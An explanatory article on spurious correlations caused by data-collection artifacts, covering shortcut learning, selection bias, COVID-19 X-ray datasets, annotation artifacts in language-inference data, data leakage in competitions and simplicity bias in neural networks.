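# Spurious correlations from data-collection artifacts, and why they are hard to find from raw data and predictions

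## What is a data-collection artifact, and when is a correlation spurious?

A data-collection artifact is a feature that correlates with the correct label in a dataset because of how people selected, recorded or labelled the examples, not because of the task itself. Machine-learning systems often rely on such features. They can then score well in their developers' own tests but fail in a new setting, where the artifact is missing or correlates with a different label. The problem occurs in medical imaging, photographs and text, and its names include shortcut learning, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

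The systems discussed here are mostly classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a chest X-ray, one of a fixed set of labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers gather a training set, which is a collection of labelled inputs, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program until its outputs mostly match the labels. A feature is any property of the input that might help to tell the labels apart, such as a pale patch in the lung, the spacing of the ribs, or a letter in the corner of the film. Before training, the developers set aside some examples as a held-out test set, to check that the classifier works on images it has not yet processed. Those examples come from the same collection as the training set, so they share its oddities. An external test set comes from a different collection process, for instance at another hospital.

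Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Its technicians lay a small metal tag beside any patient too ill to leave the ward, and the tag shows on the film. It appears on 450 of the 500 pneumonia images and on 50 of the other 500. The odds of pneumonia are 9 to 1 with the tag and 1 to 9 without it. The odds ratio is therefore 81, where 1 would mean no association. A classifier that used only the tag would label 900 of the 1,000 images correctly.

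Developers often report AUC (the area under the ROC curve) alongside or instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The tag-only classifier ranks a random pneumonia image above a random non-pneumonia image when only the pneumonia image has the tag, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two images tie with probability 0.18, which contributes 0.09, so the AUC is 0.90. At a hospital where technicians tag every patient, every pair ties and the AUC drops to 0.5.

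The tag is the artifact. Its association with pneumonia is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the collected data but not where people intend to use the classifier. A classifier that predicts pneumonia from the tag has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave that term its usual meaning, a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as the real world.

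### In the data or in the classifier

A shortcut is a property of one trained classifier, not of the dataset that contains the spurious correlation. Even when the tag appears on 90 percent of the pneumonia images, a particular classifier may not use it. To find out, one has to measure the classifier's reliance on the tag, which is how much its output changes when someone adds the tag to an image or removes it.

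An artifact can match the label perfectly without a model relying on it. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) shows this with images made by stacking two pictures. The lower picture, a coat or a dress, was the real task, and the upper picture was an artifact that always matched the label. In one version the artifact was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, and in another it was a handwritten 0 or 1. The same type of neural network scored above 99 percent on held-out images in both versions. After the researchers blanked out the upper half, the network trained with photographs still got 98.95 percent right, so it had hardly used them, while the one trained with digits fell to 50.75 percent, which is guessing. The two artifacts differed in how hard they were to learn compared with the clothing.

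Whether a classifier relies on an artifact also depends on the classifier's design. In another of Murali and colleagues' examples, a white patch sits in the bottom left corner of every even digit and the bottom right corner of every odd one. A network that is sensitive to position learns to use the patch, but a network that processes pieces of the image separately and pools the results without regard to their location cannot use it.

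In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a similar gap in text. They picked ten surface patterns that correlated with a label in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then had a language model edit each pattern out of example pairs while keeping the relation between the sentences. If a classifier's probability for the associated label fell, they counted the pattern as one it relied on. After training on the same MNLI examples, the language model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six.

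Neither model relied on a pattern with an odds ratio of 10, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". But this pattern overlaps with the task, since "She always calls" and "she never calls" contradict each other. An edit that has to preserve the contradiction may therefore leave the classifier plenty of other evidence for it. The disagreement between BERT and RoBERTa is stronger evidence that correlations in a dataset only suggest what a model might rely on.

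### Spurious for which use?

An odds ratio does not show whether a correlation is spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava start from a purely statistical definition, on which an attribute $a$ is an artifact for a label $y$ if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label, $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$. Every useful feature also meets that condition. When they ran their search on two collections of reviews labelled as positive or negative, it returned ten word features for each, with average odds ratios of about 5. These were sentiment words, which correlate with the label because the task measures sentiment. A pale patch in the lung would also have a high odds ratio for a disease that causes it.

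A better definition has to bring in the place of use. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing algorithms automatically, splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and compares training with deployment:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

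The sign $\perp$ means independence. In the X-ray example, the tag helps predict pneumonia among training-set patients whose lungs look exactly alike, but not among such patients in deployment. Half of this definition concerns deployment data, which developers usually don't have when they train the classifier and can't compute from the training set. Somebody also has to decide what "deployment" means, and the answer can differ between two buyers of the same program.

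The strength of a correlation does not determine whether it is spurious, though researchers disagree about this. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), another survey, objects to such definitions because a spurious correlation can be perfect. The objection seems right. If the technicians had tagged every pneumonia patient and nobody else, the tag would predict the label perfectly in the collected data and be just as useless at the next hospital.

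Statisticians, by contrast, call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate the difference with tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense. But it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

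Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers meant by "spurious", and only 12 papers used a causal definition. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. In 104 papers it was that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that using the feature does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it (a paper could count more than once). The metal tag meets all four criteria, but other correlations may meet only some of them. Bell and Wang point out that researchers who use the generalisation criterion rarely say which new data they have in mind. No correlation holds in every conceivable setting, so calling one spurious on this basis has no definite meaning unless the new data are specified.

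The same feature can therefore be legitimate in one use and an artifact in another. If the hospital wanted a program to find old films of patients who had been too ill to leave the ward, the tag would be relevant evidence. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of classifying photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where water in the background is a distraction if the task is to judge the bird by its body but relevant if the task is to classify by habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds being on water, from those created only by sampling, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear on every waterbird picture. It calls both spurious when the feature is not relevant to the task. Data-collection artifacts are of the second kind, although a collector who photographs waterbirds only on water can also make a real tendency look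 like a rule without exceptions.

Some medical cases remain in dispute for this reason. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside skin lesions that worry them, and one skin-cancer classifier reportedly became more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, asks whether that would be a problem in practice, since dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring worrying lesions. The ruler may be valid evidence of a doctor's concern in a clinic where the doctor has already examined the patient, but it would be an artifact for people who photograph their own skin at home.

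### The claim that such correlations are hard to see

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wrote in *Why Should I Trust You?* that artifacts of data collection can induce undesirable correlations that classifiers pick up during training. They described these correlations as "very difficult to identify just by looking at the raw data and predictions". Earlier in the paper, they make much the same point about a case from the data-leakage literature, in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data.

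The sentence is a premise of their paper, not a result. It introduces an experiment with a husky-and-wolf classifier that they made bad on purpose. The paper presents LIME, a feature attribution method that scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one prediction, so they had a reason to stress how little people see without such a tool. The claim is also fairly narrow. It concerns people who look at examples and outputs, and does not address how much one could learn from statistical tests on the dataset or from an external test set.

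People watching closely also missed the cue in the older case of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that gave the problem one of its names. The horse seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission that included a veterinarian, a circus manager and several schoolteachers concluded in September 1904 that no trick was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse under varied conditions and reported the results in his book *Clever Hans*. Shown a card with a number on it, the horse tapped correctly in 98 percent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8 percent of 49 trials when nobody present did. With large blinders on, it answered correctly 89 percent of the time when it could see the questioner and 6 percent when it could not.

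The cue was a movement of the head. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and this made the horse start tapping. When the count reached the right number, they gave a tiny upward jerk. Pfungst then made these movements deliberately. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, the horse tapped 20. When he asked for three plus four and kept still until 14, it tapped 14. In classifier terms, these were counterexamples, cases in which the artifact indicates the wrong answer. Ordinary demonstrations contained almost none, because the questioner nearly always knew the answer. Pfungst reports that onlookers who did not know about the movements never noticed him making them, however closely they watched.

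The most frequently told story about artifacts has much weaker support. In it, the army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly on held-out pictures but fails on new ones, because all the tank pictures were taken on sunny days and the others on cloudy days. Gwern collected dozens of retellings, which differ on the weather, the decade, the country and whether the network relied on the sky, the shadows or how the film was developed. None traces back to a report of the experiment. In the oldest printed version in the collection, from 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus call the story a legend. Hubert Dreyfus repeats it in a book from the same year without calling it one.

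Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a system in the early 1960s to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and published on it in 1964. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports, and mentioned no failure. The project's preliminary studies describe a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered suggesting, after a talk in Los Angeles around the early 1960s, that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern guesses that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, and that people who later retold the tank story turned Fredkin's suggestion into a finding. No document confirms the link, and nobody is known to have tested the suggestion.

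Gwern also doubts that the problem is common, since people would otherwise have plenty of real failures to cite instead of a fictional one. That inference is weak if Ribeiro and colleagues are right, because people can't report correlations they haven't noticed. And Gwern's own list includes several real cases. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich recalls a project to recognise 54 classes of insects, in which student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the pixels behind its predictions showed that they depended on the bubbles rather than the insects.

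## How does collecting data tie an irrelevant signal to the label?

When students photographed Dietterich's insects one class at a time, they unintentionally linked bubbles to species. Many data-collection artifacts are similar side effects of routines that made sense to the people who followed them. These routines can affect which examples get into the dataset, where each class comes from, how people write or label the examples, or when they record them.

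### Selection that depends on both feature and label

A hypothetical picture library has 2,000 photographs, with 500 each of wolves on snow, wolves on grass, huskies on snow and huskies on grass. Snow therefore doesn't help tell the animals apart. One editor builds a training set by favoring pictures that look typical. She accepts 90 percent of each of two groups, wolves on snow and huskies on grass, but only 10 percent of the rest. Another editor, choosing from the same library, keeps every picture with a wolf or snow and throws out 80 percent of the huskies on grass because they seem dull.

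| Photographs | In the library | Kept by the editor who likes typical pictures | Kept by the editor who drops dull ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Wolf on grass | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Husky on snow | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Husky on grass | 500 | 450 | 100 |
| Odds ratio between snow and "wolf" | 1 | 81 | 0.2 |

Snow is strong evidence for a wolf in one training set. In the other, it is evidence against a wolf, because 500 of the 600 pictures on grass show wolves but only half of those on snow do. Neither editor altered or mislabelled any pictures.

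A short calculation gives the general rule. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of cases in the population that have both the feature and the positive label, $n_{10}$ the number with the feature and the negative label, $n_{01}$ the number with only the positive label, and $n_{00}$ the number with neither. Let $s_{11}$, $s_{10}$, $s_{01}$ and $s_{00}$ be the chances that a case of each sort gets into the dataset. The expected count in each group is then $n$ times $s$. Among selected cases with the feature, the odds of a positive label are $n_{11}s_{11}/n_{10}s_{10}$, and among those without it they are $n_{01}s_{01}/n_{00}s_{00}$. Dividing the first by the second gives

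$$\text{OR}_{\text{selected}} = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}} \times \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}} = \text{OR}_{\text{population}} \times \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}}.$$

The selection factor is (0.9 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.1) = 81 for the editor who likes typical pictures and (1 × 0.2)/(1 × 1) = 0.2 for the editor who drops dull ones. Epidemiologists have long known the rule, and *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) proves it along the same lines.

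Selection on the label alone creates no association. If a developer takes every wolf picture and one husky picture in ten, then $s_{11} = s_{01} = 1$ and $s_{10} = s_{00} = 0.1$, and the factor is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Medical researchers depend on this in case-control studies, which recruit most of the people with a disease and a small fraction of those without it. The method works as long as researchers choose the healthy people independently of the exposure under study. Selection on the feature alone also leaves the odds ratio unchanged, for the same reason.

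Selection on both the signal and the label can also be harmless if their effects on inclusion multiply. Suppose a husky on grass has a 0.1 chance of inclusion, snow doubles the chance, and a wolf triples it. The chance is then 0.2 for a husky on snow, 0.3 for a wolf on grass and 0.6 for a wolf on snow. Selection multiplies the odds ratio between snow and wolf by (0.6 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.3) = 1, which leaves it unchanged. An association appears when wolves on snow are included more or less often than multiplying the two effects would give. Jiang and Ding take an example from Joseph Berkson, in which researchers study two diseases only in hospital patients. The diseases were independent in the population, but with Berkson's admission rates, patients with both were over-represented even by the multiplicative standard, so the diseases were associated in the hospital.

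The dataset does not contain the selection chances, because the rejected cases are missing from it. The editor who likes typical pictures produces the same counts as the metal tag and pneumonia in the earlier X-ray example, where nobody had rejected any films, so an odds ratio of 81 could come from either process. Outside knowledge of the selection sometimes limits what the true odds ratio could be. Jiang and Ding discuss a study of sudden infant death that found an odds ratio of 1.42 with the mother's use of antibiotics in pregnancy. If antibiotic use and the death each made a family more likely to enter the study, and did not reinforce each other in doing so, the true odds ratio is at least 1.42. The study's own table cannot confirm those conditions, so someone has to know them from how families were recruited.

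### Conditioning on a common effect

In a causal diagram, inclusion in the dataset is a "collider", a common effect of the feature and the label, with an arrow from each pointing into it. If the two causes are independent, they stay independent across all cases. Conditioning on the collider, which means looking only at cases where it takes a particular value, opens a path between its causes (Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim, 2021, *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*). Training on a dataset conditions on inclusion, because every example in the dataset was included. The selection formula adds the size and direction of the resulting association, which is zero in the multiplicative case.

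*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) gives an early demonstration with language models. About half of all people were female in 1850 and about half are now, so a date should not help predict a person's gender. But people mostly need education, money or position to become notable enough for a Wikipedia biography, and women's access to these has grown over time. Suppose that a man born in one century was ten times as likely as a woman to get an entry, and a man born in a later century twice as likely. The odds that a biography is about a woman would then be 1/10 for the earlier century and 1/2 for the later one, which gives an odds ratio of 5. If the disadvantage had stayed at ten to one, Wikipedia would contain few women, but the date would not help predict gender.

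McMilin gave BERT and RoBERTa bland sentences with the pronoun blanked out, such as one saying that somebody was a teenager in 1953, and recorded the probability they assigned to male and female pronouns. The years ranged from 1801 to 2011, and both models gave more probability to female pronouns for later years, with correlation coefficients above 0.75. The pattern was similar but somewhat weaker when the sentences named countries, which McMilin ordered by an index of gender equality.

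These trends fit the selection account but don't rule out other explanations. McMilin based the causal diagram on intuition and domain knowledge, and the models were trained on much besides biographies. Old texts may also mention men more often for reasons largely unrelated to who gets an entry. A comparison using the names of Reddit discussion groups comes closer to testing the account. RoBERTa's training text included web pages that Reddit users had shared, while BERT's did not, and BERT's association between group name and gender was only a fifth to a tenth as strong as RoBERTa's. However, many group names are not gender-neutral, as McMilin acknowledges, and RoBERTa differs from BERT in more than its exposure to Reddit. McMilin calls for more robust testing of this.

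### Classes from different sources

Choosing examples by their label is safe only if both classes come from the same population. When a developer takes the positives from one place and the negatives from another, every difference between the two places predicts the label. Pooling data from hospitals with different disease rates has a similar but milder effect.

The first public collections of COVID-19 X-rays are an extreme case. Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020) traced where the images came from in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*. The most widely used collection, started by Joseph Cohen, consisted of images from publications, websites and PDF files. About 450 of its 650 images showed COVID-19 and only 20 showed no finding, so many people who needed normal lungs for comparison used a set of more than 5,000 X-rays of children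 aged one to five from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou. In Cohen's collection, the youngest patient with a recorded age was 20, and the mean age was 54.

A classifier trained on such a mixture can separate the classes by rib cage size. In the formula, the chance of selection is zero for adults without COVID-19 and for children with it, so the denominator is zero and the odds ratio is infinite. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, list five published studies that used the children's images for the pneumonia or normal class. They think the resulting models probably classified images by age, though they did not test those models.

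Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, showed that besides age, which a reader could notice, the sources differ in ways that have nothing to do with the patient's chest. They took Cohen's collection and three others, including the Guangzhou children, and scaled each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels. They then covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a neural network to identify the collection from the remaining border. For every pair of collections, its AUC was between 0.928 and 0.999. When they evened out the contrast, cropped the images to similar proportions and used a somewhat smaller square, the AUC still ranged from 0.921 to 0.997.

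The COVID-19 images were the hardest to assign to the right collection. With the large square, the network got only 88 of the 144 right, but the AUC stayed high because the network rarely mistook other images for them. Maguolo and Nanni suspect that Cohen's collection lacks a distinctive look because doctors all over the world contributed to it, while each of the other collections has one. If so, a network can separate the classes by recognising the negatives.

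Their other experiment supports this reading. They trained the network to separate Cohen's images from two of the other collections, again with the centre blacked out, and tested it with negatives from a third. It labelled nearly everything, including the unfamiliar negatives, as coming from Cohen's collection. The AUC was 0.68 or 0.62 when the third collection contained mostly adults, and about 0.4 when it contained the Guangzhou children.

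The border holds almost no information about the disease, so any published classifier trained on these mixtures could have scored well without learning to detect COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues later directly examined what such classifiers relied on.

Choosing better-matched sources reduces the problem without removing it. Ben Ahmed and colleagues cropped their X-rays to the lungs, which removed most of the letters and arrows in the corners. They first trained a network on COVID-19 images from Hanover and pneumonia images from the United States. Its AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. When they instead took both classes from the health system of the Valencia region, where one team had prepared all the images in the same way, the AUC was 0.96 on held-out images and 0.63 on images from other sources.

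The two Valencian sets still differed in time and place. According to Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues, the COVID-19 images came from 11 hospitals between February and April 2020, and the earlier set came from a single hospital between 2009 and 2017. Any change in scanners or procedures over those years would correlate with the label. This is hard to avoid with a new disease, because only images taken before it appeared are certain to be negative.

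Even one hospital can contain several sources in this sense. Technicians prefer to X-ray a standing patient from behind, but they usually X-ray from the front if the patient cannot leave the bed. In two Spanish collections, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that signs of COVID-19 were significantly more common in the front views. The direction of the beam changes how the image looks, so a classifier can use it to predict the label, much as it can use the metal tag.

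### The habits of people who write and label examples

Paid workers write the examples for many text datasets. They did so for SNLI, a forerunner of the MNLI collection of sentence pairs. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely not true (contradiction).

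Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone. The task is to judge how two sentences relate, so one of them should not be enough. But the classifier got 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MNLI right, compared with 34 and 35 percent for always choosing the most common label.

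The workers' wording explains much of this. For entailment, they tended to make the caption vaguer. They replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and they dropped words for a person's gender. For neutral sentences, they added something plausible that the caption left open, often a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

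Sentence length also helped predict the label. Half of the sentences with twelve or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the caption. Among the entailed sentences, 8.8 percent used only words from the caption, compared with 0.2 percent of the others.

Gururangan and colleagues offer two reasons for these habits. One is that workers who have to write many sentences save time by reusing a few recipes that work. The other is that the example in the instructions influenced them. It paired a caption about two dogs running through a field with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and one about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence. "Animals" and "outdoors" were both among the words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses were typical of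 neutral sentences. The match is suggestive, but the researchers inferred the motives from the finished text, without interviewing workers or comparing different instructions.

They also split the test examples by whether the one-sentence classifier got them right. Three leading systems of the time, which read both sentences, scored 92 to 93 percent on the SNLI examples it got right and 69 to 73 percent on those it got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that these systems relied heavily on the workers' habits. The examples the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap probably overstates this reliance somewhat.

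The workers' sentences fit their labels. For example, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks. The problem is that words like "no" appear more often in contradictions than in other sentences, and deleting examples can make the problem worse. If a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", which sets $s_{11}$ to zero in the selection formula, the remaining sentences with "no" are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a sign that the label is *not* contradiction.

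Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, bring writers' habits under the same formula. They imagine a fair stock of possible examples in which a given word appears equally often with either of two labels. A person draws an example from it, but if the word occurs with the "wrong" label, the person rejects the example with probability $r$ and draws again. For every example that pairs the word with the favoured label, $1-r$ examples with the other label survive. The share of the word's appearances that carry the favoured label is therefore

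$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This share is one half with no bias and 0.83 with $r = 0.8$. With more data from the same people, the observed share settles more firmly at 0.83 instead of moving back towards one half. More data also makes even slight biases statistically detectable, which Gardner and colleagues use to build a test.

They claim only that the outcome looks roughly as if writers thought this way, not that writers actually do. Their fair stock is also a strong assumption. It implies that no single word should predict the label in a task that requires real understanding of language, so even "amazing" would be an artifact in film reviews. That is too strict for somebody who only wants to sort reviews, not test whether a machine understands them.

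The habits of people who only label examples also affect the data. Radiologists usually know something about a patient before they read the image, and their written reports reflect it. One large American collection used automatic text processing to extract its labels from such reports. According to a later assessment cited by Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues, the reported finding could not be confirmed from the image in a substantial fraction of cases. If a radiologist reports pneumonia partly because the patient is very ill, any visible sign of severe illness will correlate with the label, even when the lungs show little.

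### Traces of the outcome

A feature can also predict the label because its value was determined after the outcome. For example, the number of sick days in a person's file is strong evidence that they fell ill, but it can't help a program predict who will fall ill, because nobody has that number at the time of the prediction. Data miners call this leakage, which *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines as information about the target that should not be legitimately available to the model.

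Medical images contain such traces when doctors have already begun treatment. A pneumothorax is a collapse of the lung caused by air around it, and doctors usually drain the air through a tube called a chest drain. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues report that 80 percent of the images labelled as pneumothorax in the same American collection showed a chest drain, often with no other sign of the condition. A classifier trained on these images could learn to detect the drain and so identify patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

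The patient-ID case that Ribeiro and colleagues mention comes from a 2008 competition in which Siemens supplied mammography data on 1,712 women, 118 of whom had cancer. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) describe how their team won. The ID numbers fell into separate ranges. The cancer rate was 36 percent among the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 1 percent between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7 percent above 4,000,000. Within that top range, all 18 cancer patients had numbers below 4,870,000, as did only three healthy patients. The pattern also held in the test data.

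One task in the competition was to identify as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. In rankings by the team's models, the first cancer patient usually appeared within about 200 names when the models didn't use the ID, and at around 1,100 when they did.

The team guessed that the organisers had merged data from different institutions, but the organisers later explained that they had mixed examples from different time periods to include more cancer cases. The ID number therefore mainly identified the source of each example, so the case resembles the COVID-19 collections as much as the sick days. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) discuss in *Medical Data Mining* whether this should count as leakage. If patients were placed in a group because they had cancer, as seems to have happened here, the group is a consequence of the outcome and no model should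 use it. If the groups were regions with different cancer rates, the information would be legitimate, although an ID number would be an unusual way to provide it.

Deleting the ID column would not have solved the problem. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict a patient's ID range from the 117 image measurements that every competitor had, using only suspicious spots that were not cancerous. They reached an AUC of 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for IDs above 4,870,000. The measurements therefore carried information about the source, and so about its cancer rate. The team concluded that every entry in the competition had probably benefited from this information without the competitors knowing.

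Deleting the outcome from a dataset can leave a pattern that reveals it. In another 2008 competition, which Rosset and colleagues also won, the task was to find patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from the records. Some patients had no other diagnosis, so their records now listed no condition, even though a separate field still marked each one as a record of a condition. In the test data, every such record was a pneumonia case.

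The team estimated that this gap alone gave an AUC of 0.84, higher than the runner-up's 0.83. Their own entry reached 0.88, even without the feature they had built to exploit the gap, because their software constructed an equivalent from the other fields. Entering the number of diagnosis codes as categories instead of a quantity was enough to raise one model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.88. A developer could easily have made that choice for ordinary technical reasons and believed the improvement was genuine.

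Rosset and colleagues recommend using only data recorded before the moment of prediction, but databases often overwrite old records. They had this problem when predicting which companies would buy certain IBM products. The purchase data correctly came from a later year than the other data, but the companies' websites were available only in their current form. The name of one product, WebSphere, predicted purchases of it well, most likely because customers mentioned it on their websites after buying it. The team removed the product names by hand but could not rule out that subtler traces remained.

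## Why does a classifier learn the artifact instead of the task?

Rosset and colleagues had to remove the product names by hand because nothing in ordinary training would have done it for them. Developers usually train a classifier by empirical risk minimisation. They look for values of the program's adjustable numbers, called weights, that make its average error on the training set as small as possible:

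$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the output of the classifier with weights $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ grows as the output gets further from the label. The classifier is usually trained by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

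The loss formula has no term for how the examples were collected, so a weight that responds to the metal tag lowers the loss in the same way as one that responds to a pale patch in the lung. Suppose that in the imaginary hospital, the visible signs in the lungs point to the right diagnosis for 80 percent of patients, the tag does so for 90 percent, and the two go wrong independently. On a film with signs of pneumonia but no tag, the lungs give odds of 4 to 1 for pneumonia and the missing tag gives odds of 9 to 1 against it. The combined odds are 4 to 9 for pneumonia, so the best guess is "no pneumonia". The classifier that makes the fewest errors on these data therefore follows the tag whenever the two disagree.

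Common methods of improving a model can increase its reliance on spurious features. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression on inputs with a core part, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious part that correlates with the core. To measure reliance, they kept the spurious part of an example, swapped in an unrelated core, and checked whether the prediction still varied with the original label. On average, it did not when the model had enough data and was trained only to minimise error. But developers often add a penalty on large weights, because this reduces error on held-out data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty strength with the lowest held-out error lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rises as the penalty gets stronger. One intuition is that a penalty on squared weights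 is smaller when the weight is spread over correlated features. If two features are nearly identical, a single weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two weights of 0.5 add 0.5 in total.

### Why the easier signal tends to win

Many datasets offer several ways to predict the label, some easier to learn than others. A classifier telling white swans from bears could use colour, which works except for polar bears, or shape, which nearly always works but requires a more complicated rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested which kind of signal neural networks use. It measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes.

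One of their datasets stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, much like the stacked clothing pictures described earlier. Both halves indicated the label. Four types of network classified the images perfectly, but all four relied only on the digit, and shuffling the photographs among the test images did not change their outputs. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

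In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95 percent of the labels, while each of several complex features could predict all of them. The networks reached about 95 percent accuracy on test data, but only 50 percent when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. When that feature was removed from the training data, the same types of network learned the complex ones and scored 100 percent. Error minimisation alone does not explain why the networks had relied on the simple feature, since the complex features would have given fewer errors. But the networks got 98 to nearly 100 percent of the training examples right, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong, which left little training error for the complex features to remove.

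*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network can learn an easy signal instead of a harder one. In its setup, each input is a list of numbers that are either +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third number equals the label in almost every example. A small network trained by gradient descent ends up classifying by the third number. As the lists get longer, its accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples where that number matches the label and 0 percent on the rest. This happens even when there is roughly enough data for the network to learn the true rule if the third number were uninformative.

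The network learns to use the third number sooner because that number is useful on its own. As the network becomes confident about most examples, those examples influence the weights less. With the loss function in this model, an example's influence is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin by which the network gets it right. This value is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Most of the examples from which the network could have learned the true rule then barely affect training.

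The proof requires counterexamples to be very rare. In simulations with more of them, the network later learned the true rule but also kept the shortcut in a separate group of units.

Other recent work supports a weaker version of what Shah and colleagues found. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar preference in images that differ mainly in texture. Networks relied on a few broad patterns of light and dark, although the many fine details predicted the label better. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that the strength of the bias depends on the training procedure. The experiment again used stacked digits and vehicles, with digits that matched the label 95 percent of the time and vehicle photographs that always matched it. On the worst of the four combinations of digit and vehicle for each network, accuracy was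 0.8 percent with standard gradient descent and 14 percent with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight. Guessing would give 50 percent, so both kinds of network still mostly followed the digit.

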